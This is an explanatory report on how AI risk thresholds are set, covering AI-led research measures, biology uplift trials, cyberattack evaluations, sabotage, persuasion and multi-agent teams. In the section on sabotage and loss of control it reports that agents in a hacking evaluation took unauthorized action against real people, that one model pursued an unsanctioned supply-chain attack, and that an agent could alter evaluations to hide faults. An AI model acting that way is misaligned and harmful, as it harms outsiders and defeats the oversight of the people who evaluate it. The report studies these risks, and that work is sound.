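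Epoch also warns that its list reflects how people do research. AI agents may not need to write memos summarizing their findings for one another, for example. If a company stopped writing such memos, that task could stay at level 2 forever while research went on without people. A threshold that required level 5 on every task might then never be met. Whoever sets the threshold would have to remove obsolete tasks, add new ones, and state who makes those decisions.

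### How companies have used the ratings

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure uses Epoch's levels. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. That figure is for August, up from below 1% in February.

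The Chinese news story *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the automation levels.

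More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Since 26% was at level 4 ("leads"), more than 64% was at level 3. If a fifth of that level 3 work moved up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 39%. This figure can change quickly because it counts only work that has reached level 4. Modest improvements in many tasks that were already close to level 4 could account for much of the rise since February.

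The method could overstate or understate the figure. Claude may be too generous or too harsh in judging work done by Claude. The documents may also make AI's share look too large, because an agent that writes code leaves a complete log, while two researchers who agree over lunch to drop a project may leave no record of the decision. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such measures, which should help if they can reclassify a sample of tasks themselves.

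OpenAI has used Epoch's six phases to classify its agents' output, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Between January and August 2026, use grew in every phase. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs later grew considerably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of output.

That last finding is less reassuring than it seems, because a decision can be stated in few words. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code for an experiment and 50 tokens recommending that the company cancel it. Planning would then make up about 0.1% of its output, even if researchers followed every recommendation. OpenAI separately states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which is much better evidence of human control than the token count.

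Evidence from OpenAI's internal help desks is closer to a measure of automation. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main internal support channel also declined, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers seem to be turning to agents for help instead of colleagues. Unlike a count of tokens, an automation level could record this change.

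*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, states that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday and an agent can run day and night, so a ratio of 5.7 is equivalent to about two agents running continuously for each researcher at work. The ratio doesn't measure what the agents achieved or how much they did without help.

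The ratio is not typical of every researcher either. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. A few teams may therefore have gone much further in using agents than the average suggests.

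An average can also hide differences between tasks. If half of a company's tasks were at level 2 and half at level 4, the average would be 3, although no task was at that level. OpenAI's November success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, but they measure how often agents succeed, not how much people leave to them.

### What an average can hide

Pistillo and colleagues object that a company-wide share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. People might still do or direct most of the company's work while AI leads one project from the choice of experiments to the final report. If that project improves the company's AI systems, its results could speed up the next round of the same work.

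Suppose two companies each have four lines of research, and each line consists of one task from each of Epoch's six phases. At each company, AI leads six of the 24 tasks, and the other 18 are at level 3.

| Line of research | Tasks AI leads at Company A | Tasks AI leads at Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Making models run faster | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Preparing training data | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Designing new models | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
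| Testing for dangerous abilities | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Whole company | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

Both companies would report that AI leads 25% of their research, with an average automation level of 3.25. But at Company A, people still make the decisions in at least four tasks in every line of research, while at Company B, people only supervise and approve when the work is on making models run faster. A threshold of "AI leads half of all research" would treat the two companies alike.

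Publishing a level for each kind of task would not be enough to distinguish the two companies. If the six tasks at Company A come from six different phases, AI leads one task in four in every phase at both companies. The difference appears only when somebody follows each project from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask for both a level for each category and a warning flag on any line of research in which every task is at level 4 or above. A California agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

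An average is more likely to hide such a line if the tasks that AI leads cluster together. If those tasks were scattered at random and made up 26% of all tasks, AI would have about a 0.03% chance (0.26⁶) of leading all six tasks in a given line. A company with 100 lines of research would then be very unlikely to have even one such line.

Clustering seems more likely, however, because AI does best where a computer can check the result, and some projects consist mostly of such work. Suppose AI leads 90% of the tasks in ten of the 100 lines and about 19% in the rest. The overall share is still 26%, but the chance that AI leads all six tasks in any given one of those ten lines is now 53% (0.9⁶). The company would then have about five lines led entirely by AI, which outsiders could not infer from the published figure.

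Even when six tasks are each rated level 4, the loop may not be closed, because a person may still approve each result and decide when to pass it to the next stage. That person might catch a serious mistake, unless approval has become a formality. A list of separate tasks may also leave out the work of passing results between stages. This is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to rate lines of research from end to end as well as the tasks within them.

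Small samples would make detailed reports less reliable. Anthropic's 15,000 tasks average about 40 for each of its most detailed categories. If AI led ten of those 40, the true share of AI-led tasks in that category could be from about 14% to 40%. A company looking for lines of work led by AI would do better to examine whole projects than to divide a general sample into smaller groups.

Automation levels also leave out how much an agent can do with its freedom. An agent that makes programs run faster on AI chips may work almost unsupervised, but its decisions are narrow. An automated researcher that designed new models and influenced how the company trained and tested them could affect every later system. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a second measure, covering the resources and access that agents can use without human approval.

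They consider computing power especially important because ideas for improving AI are of little use unless they can be tested. An agent that can start experiments on ten chips might find a small improvement, but with 10,000 chips it could train a model of its own. Access to training runs and to the company's evaluations also matters, since an agent that could alter an evaluation might hide faults in the next model.

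Limits on individual agents are not enough if the agents can work together. If a company lets each of 1,000 agents use ten chips without asking, the agents could pool their allowances and control 10,000 chips. Each agent would still be within its limit, and the company's automation levels could stay the same.

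## Which dangers each kind of scale shows or hides

Neither the automation levels nor a time horizon measured on one agent would change if a thousand agents pooled their computing power. Role and task scales also miss some dangers, though different ones. Whoever writes a threshold therefore has to start from a particular danger and ask which scale would show it.

### Biological weapons

An AI model that answers a novice's questions about laboratory work is near the bottom of any autonomy scale, because the person carries out all the steps. It could still be dangerous if its answers let people make a weapon they could not have made otherwise. An autonomy threshold would miss this danger almost completely.

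The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons instead concerns uplift: whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Testing the model alone is much cheaper than measuring how much it helps novices. By 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but those scores would be enough to judge uplift only if they predicted what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

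*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that checked this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The others had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

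Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without it.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A threshold based only on finished weapons would miss this kind of progress.

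So few people finished that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Combining results from all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If "significantly help" means doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial doesn't settle whether mid-2025 models had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

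One likely reason for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is that experts write the test questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI requested their materials sooner than those without it, but requested the right ones about as often. Much of the work also depends on seeing and handling things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to it.

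The trial can't show that a model from late 2026 is safe. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, and nobody used anything newer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The evidence that test scores are a poor measure of uplift should stay relevant for longer. In future, scores could also understate uplift. Two models might have the same score, but one might help novices far more because it identified what they had misunderstood.

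The participants were also novices working alone, so the trial is not evidence about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns AI that could substitute for rare specialists. A well-resourced team could recognize a bad answer and ask a better question, so high test scores may be a better guide to what AI could do for such a team than to what it could do for a beginner.

### Cyberattack

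Task scales have shown danger most clearly in hacking. An attack on a network takes place almost entirely on computers, so a test can include most of the steps, and the AI doesn't need a novice to carry out its instructions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

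To test a whole attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Models soon improved faster than AISI had forecast. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. In April Mythos Preview got stuck on a second network, which included industrial control systems, but a newer version completed all of the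 institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI responded by building harder networks. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for attackers to follow. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that its design went through a security review. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

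The attempts are few, but the change since April is too large to be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Twelve successes in twelve attempts, on a harder network, imply a rate of at least 74%.

The other anchors would have been less informative. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. To replace a penetration tester, an AI would also have to agree on the limits of the test with a client and explain the findings afterwards, which a criminal doesn't need to do. On an autonomy scale, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have been at the same level because both worked without human help, although only one of them got in.

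#### What the missing defenders leave open

Nobody was defending Zero Energy, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions.

The lack of defenders could make a large difference. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, and stopped the attack as soon as it noticed one, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed would get through only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance of noticing each step were 1%, the attacker would get through about 72% of the time. In April AISI said its networks also had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model had no reason to avoid detection. A model told to avoid detection might be better at it than these tests suggest. It might also finish before anyone had read the alerts,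 if the whole attack took only five hours.

The tests' lack of defenders matters much less for the many small organizations with nobody watching their networks. For them, the tests are fairly realistic once an attacker has some access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not wait for a test with defenders before advising that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

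The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks smaller on another set of tests than on Zero Energy, where success rose from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Both results could follow from the same improvement, because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. A model that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time will finish about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If it completes each step 99.5% of the time, it will finish about 85% of the time. So a threshold of "can take over a whole network" may give almost no warning, since one model can be far below it and the next far above. Testing models on separate challenges or counting the steps they complete would give earlier warning.

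Skeptics have questioned whether any of these scores imply real danger. Epoch AI relays their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but safeguards on public models may have helped prevent one. AISI's tests without safeguards better reflect what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

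### Sabotage and loss of control

Skill is a smaller part of the danger when the attacker might be a company's own AI system. Anthropic has a threshold for what it calls misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems whose goals may differ from those their developers intended. It covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that also have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage, deliberately or not, that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

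Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies. A model there might influence the training of its successors, or manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Suppose one company uses a model only to answer customers' questions, while another lets the same model write its training code and review the work of other models. The model would have the same test scores at both companies and could replace the same workers. But only the second company would be near Anthropic's threshold, and it might cross it in an afternoon by giving the model access to more of its systems. An evaluator who only tested the model before release would not know that the company had crossed the threshold.

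ExxonMobil's permission levels fit this danger better than any measure of skill, but people can rely heavily on a model that has little permission. For example, a model that may only give advice has a low permission level. If researchers follow its advice about which safety tests to run without checking that advice, a mistake could do great harm. Epoch AI's automation levels would capture some of this reliance because they describe how people actually do the work.

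The threshold is hard to apply precisely because Anthropic doesn't define "highly", "extensive" or "moderate", and two careful assessors could disagree about each. A developer could make the judgment easier to check by listing the systems that a model can alter without approval and the decisions that people no longer review. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether the model is inclined to sabotage anything, which no role, task or autonomy scale measures.

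Anthropic's policy addresses this by calling for different evidence as models improve. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage. At first the argument can rely heavily on what the systems cannot do. Later it will probably need to combine restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the systems don't tend to deceive people. At this threshold, Anthropic itself commits only to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In an earlier trial of such a description, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

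Access was also central to the danger in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. If the agents involved had been in a sealed environment, they could not have affected anyone outside it, even with the same skills.

AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services that the victims depend on. The evaluation was meant to measure ability at a task, and readers would not have learned from a score for that task that the agents could reach outsiders or would act without permission.

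Evidence about inclination can also be mixed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's previous models. Both can be true if the model behaves better in most situations and worse in a few, and for sabotage those few matter more than the average.

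### Persuasion

An AI system that could persuade its overseers to agree with it might not need to get around them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who persuade for a living or for sport. In most of their experiments, persuaders held text conversations with members of the British public about policy questions. The researchers measured how far each person's agreement with a policy moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something else.

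AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

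A role threshold could easily miss a system's ability to persuade in writing. Canvassers work face to face and debaters speak aloud, so a system that only writes might be unable to replace either, however persuasive it was. Safety frameworks also use jobs chosen for reasons other than persuasion. A company could check every duty of its research engineers without testing persuasion, because engineers seldom need much of it.

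A time horizon would hardly register this advantage in persuasion either. The median conversation was a short task, at 14 minutes, and a system that does short tasks far better than any person doesn't get a longer horizon than one that barely passes them. An autonomy scale would not distinguish a chatbot that changes minds from one that doesn't, since both hold the conversation alone. Only a direct comparison with human persuaders would reveal the advantage.

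Even that comparison depends on how much the AI can write and how quickly. The researchers also tested a version limited to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. It did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI and studied its answers. The ordinary version wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. A safety test should let the AI work at whatever speed it would have in practice. Restricting it to human speed might seem fairer to evaluators, but here that would have removed the AI's whole advantage.

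The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits how much a single conversation could affect an election several months away, and paid volunteers may be easier to engage than voters. It is much less reassuring when a person has to decide immediately, such as an employee who is asked to give an agent more access and only has to be convinced until they approve the request.

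### Abilities with no human counterpart

The debaters could at least attempt the same conversations as the AI, but some AI work has no human equivalent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to a Live Science report that month. No university could put 10,000 mathematicians to work on one problem for those 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

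If every agent had worked throughout, the effort would have totaled 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. This total is not the system's time horizon, because a time horizon requires people who have done the task, and nobody had solved the problem before. METR's measure also counts only serial work, whereas thousands of agents can explore different approaches in parallel.

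A modest time horizon therefore doesn't rule out a very large achievement when a computer can check the answers. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 agents will almost certainly find one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is more than 99.99%). Real attempts are less independent, but the same reasoning applies to finding software weaknesses, where an attacker can also check automatically whether an idea works.

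Role scales have a similar limit. No human worker can be copied 10,000 times, so an assessor could say only that the system had done something no mathematician had. The Superhuman level in Morris and colleagues' grid covers this, but it is the top level, so a system slightly better than the best person would get the same rating as one that did what no human institution could. An autonomy scale would show that the agents worked with little help, but not how many there were.

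A threshold for dangers of this kind could refer to the number of agents a company can run at once and how fast they work, as well as each agent's ability. It could also refer to a measured effect, such as a faster rate of discovery.

### Groups of agents

Large numbers of agents also create risks that a test of a single agent can't measure. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same assignments to one agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same Claude model.

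In one assignment, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed at most 14 treatments among the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, a program that met the budget would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide how far to favor safety over cost.

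With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught on average 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second assignment, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this assignment, at 3 points, so the results don't show that teams generally become less safe as models improve. Testing one agent, or testing a team on only one assignment, would not have predicted how the team behaved on the other.

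Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data. When they discovered that it was missing patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news assignment.

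Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its assignments made some sacrifice unavoidable, so other teams may have much smaller gaps.

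A role threshold that refers to a team, like Google DeepMind's, compares what the AI and the human team can produce. A group of agents could match the human team's output and still skip a safety check that the people would have made. Most task tests use one agent, so they would miss this problem. An autonomy scale may make the problem look smaller, since a manager agent that approves the others' work can count as their user.

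Testing each model separately also misses what attackers can do by combining models. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used two safe models together to accomplish harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. A developer could correctly report that its model had failed the test, while someone using it with another company's model accomplished the harmful task. Developers can't test every combination, but they can at least test the groups of agents they run themselves.

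### Matching the anchor to the danger

The table sets out what an assessor would learn about each danger from each kind of scale, and what other evidence would help most.

| Danger | Role scale | Task scale | Autonomy scale | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Can show that AI replaces a scarce specialist, but not how much it helps novices | Shows knowledge, but can overstate help to novices | Hides the danger when people do the work | Trials of people with and without AI |
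| Cyberattack | May show it late, because the job includes work that attackers don't need | Shows it well on undefended networks | Shows only that the AI needs no help | Tests against active defenders |
| Sabotage | Hides the system's access and inclinations | Can show skill at subterfuge | Shows part of it, if it covers permissions and actual use | Records of access and reliance, and tests of behavior |
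| Persuasion | Hides it unless the job depends on persuasion in writing | Shows it in direct comparisons with people, but not in a time horizon | Hides it | Tests at the AI's normal speed, with later follow-up |
| Abilities with no human counterpart | Has no job to compare | Has no human time to compare | Hides the number and speed of agents | Measured effects and the number of agents |
| Groups of agents | May show what a team can produce, but not how safely it works | Hides it if only one agent takes the test | Can hide it if AI managers count as users | Tests of whole groups |

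Task scales look strongest for hacking and persuasion, but testers already knew to look for those dangers. Role and autonomy scales are vaguer, yet they can reveal a change that nobody has thought to test for. If a company finds that it no longer needs a particular group of employees, or that nobody has checked an agent's work for a month, it has a reason to investigate even if no test score has changed.

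## Judging a threshold crossed: Anthropic and automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has checked its own work against a threshold for automated AI research since October 2024. Before that, it had a threshold for AI that could survive without people. Over three years, it has anchored its thresholds at different times to autonomy, a job and a measured effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the current version. The company's records and two outside reviews make it possible to compare what each anchor would have detected.

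### From replication to research

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term roughly means that a model could keep itself running, copy itself to other computers and get around obstacles without human help. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards.

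In October 2024 Anthropic demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint", which would trigger only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels first considered, called for the stronger safeguards.

The threshold was based on autonomy, but Anthropic tested for it with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best.

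The same revision added the threshold for AI research, which covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic was concerned that AI could advance faster than the company could evaluate it. In March 2025 it separated the two abilities into different levels. This seems sensible, because a model might replace a junior researcher well before it dramatically sped up the whole field.

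The policy, rewritten in February 2026, no longer based its threshold on an entry-level researcher but on AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, others to mean doubling the rate at which AI's abilities improve. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the latter.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Anchor |
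|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomy |
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | A job or an effect |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | A job, then an effect |
| February 2026 | Two years of past progress in one year | An effect |
| April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as improvement in AI's abilities | An effect |
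| July 2026 | Replacing the entire research staff, or doubled progress that seems likely to accelerate further | A job or an effect |

### What counts as doubled progress

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic can meet the threshold either through acceleration or by replacing its entire research staff with AI at up to five times the cost.

Acceleration has several conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

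Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, two years of such progress would happen in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

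If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Automated research would therefore have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the rate of progress overall.

The July revision also made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress was steady or slowing. Suppose that good ideas become harder to find, so that people working without AI would make progress at half the old rate, and AI tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what people could do alone, but the growing difficulty of research and the help from AI might go on canceling each other out. Anthropic wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement",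 in which AI systems improve their successors at an increasing rate.

This exclusion is reasonable for a threshold about speed. But the company in this example would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand much less about how it made its newest models. Progress could also speed up suddenly if whatever was slowing it down went away. A company that cares about human control would have to track its dependence on AI separately, perhaps with automation levels.

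### When the tests ran out

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. One reason was that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The change gave assessors more freedom to use new evidence but also left more to their judgment.

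In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and better software around the model. According to the card, none of them thought so. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

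Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview for the model's system card in April. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. These respondents may well have misunderstood the question, but following up only on answers that suggest danger can lower the number of such answers and cannot raise it.

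A sample of 16 is also too small to rule out a sizable minority view. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

METR criticized this kind of evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially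 before automating all of it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* treats the miscounted answer as resolved but reaches the same conclusion. It also notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and there were no public reports that it had done so. Such reports can only appear after a model is released, so their absence does not help a company that has to decide before then.

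#### How well people judge their own speed

METR had good reason to distrust the survey, because it had already found that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

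That slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data, from which METR estimated that AI now reduced working time by 18% among developers who returned from the first trial, though the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The true reduction was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held back tasks for which they especially wanted it.

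The size of the misjudgment is the result that still matters. The developers underestimated their time by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). Anthropic's staff may be better judges of their own work, and the error may be smaller when AI helps a great deal. But with an error that large, people who report doubled productivity in a survey could be only about a third more productive.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

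Even a perfect measurement of productivity would not reveal the rate of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, describes AI's contribution on a scale of labor acceleration. A value of 3 means that AI helps as much as if the research staff worked three times as fast. To convert this into overall progress, the calculation is:

2/5 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.6

Tripling the speed of labor makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Under the formula, three quarters of the added speed counts, so the part of progress that depends on labor becomes 2.5 times as fast (1 + 0.75 × 2). That part makes up two fifths of progress. The other three fifths, which could come from buying more chips, for example, continues at the old rate.

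For a labor acceleration of *L*, the formula simplifies to 1 + 0.3 × (*L* − 1). Labor would have to be about 4.3 times as fast for progress to double.

Anthropic's clarification in April made a large difference to whether the threshold had been met. In February, the median estimate among the 16 surveyed staff was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, Anthropic would, by that estimate, already have met it when the rewritten policy took effect. But by Greenblatt's arithmetic, doubled productivity makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

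Later surveys produced higher numbers. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a summary of Anthropic's data, reports a roughly fourfold increase in perceived productivity among 130 staff in May 2026. By the formula, this would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which is almost at the threshold. If the staff overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's trial, the true increase would be about 2.7-fold and progress only 1.5 times as fast, so an error of that size could determine whether the company had to act.

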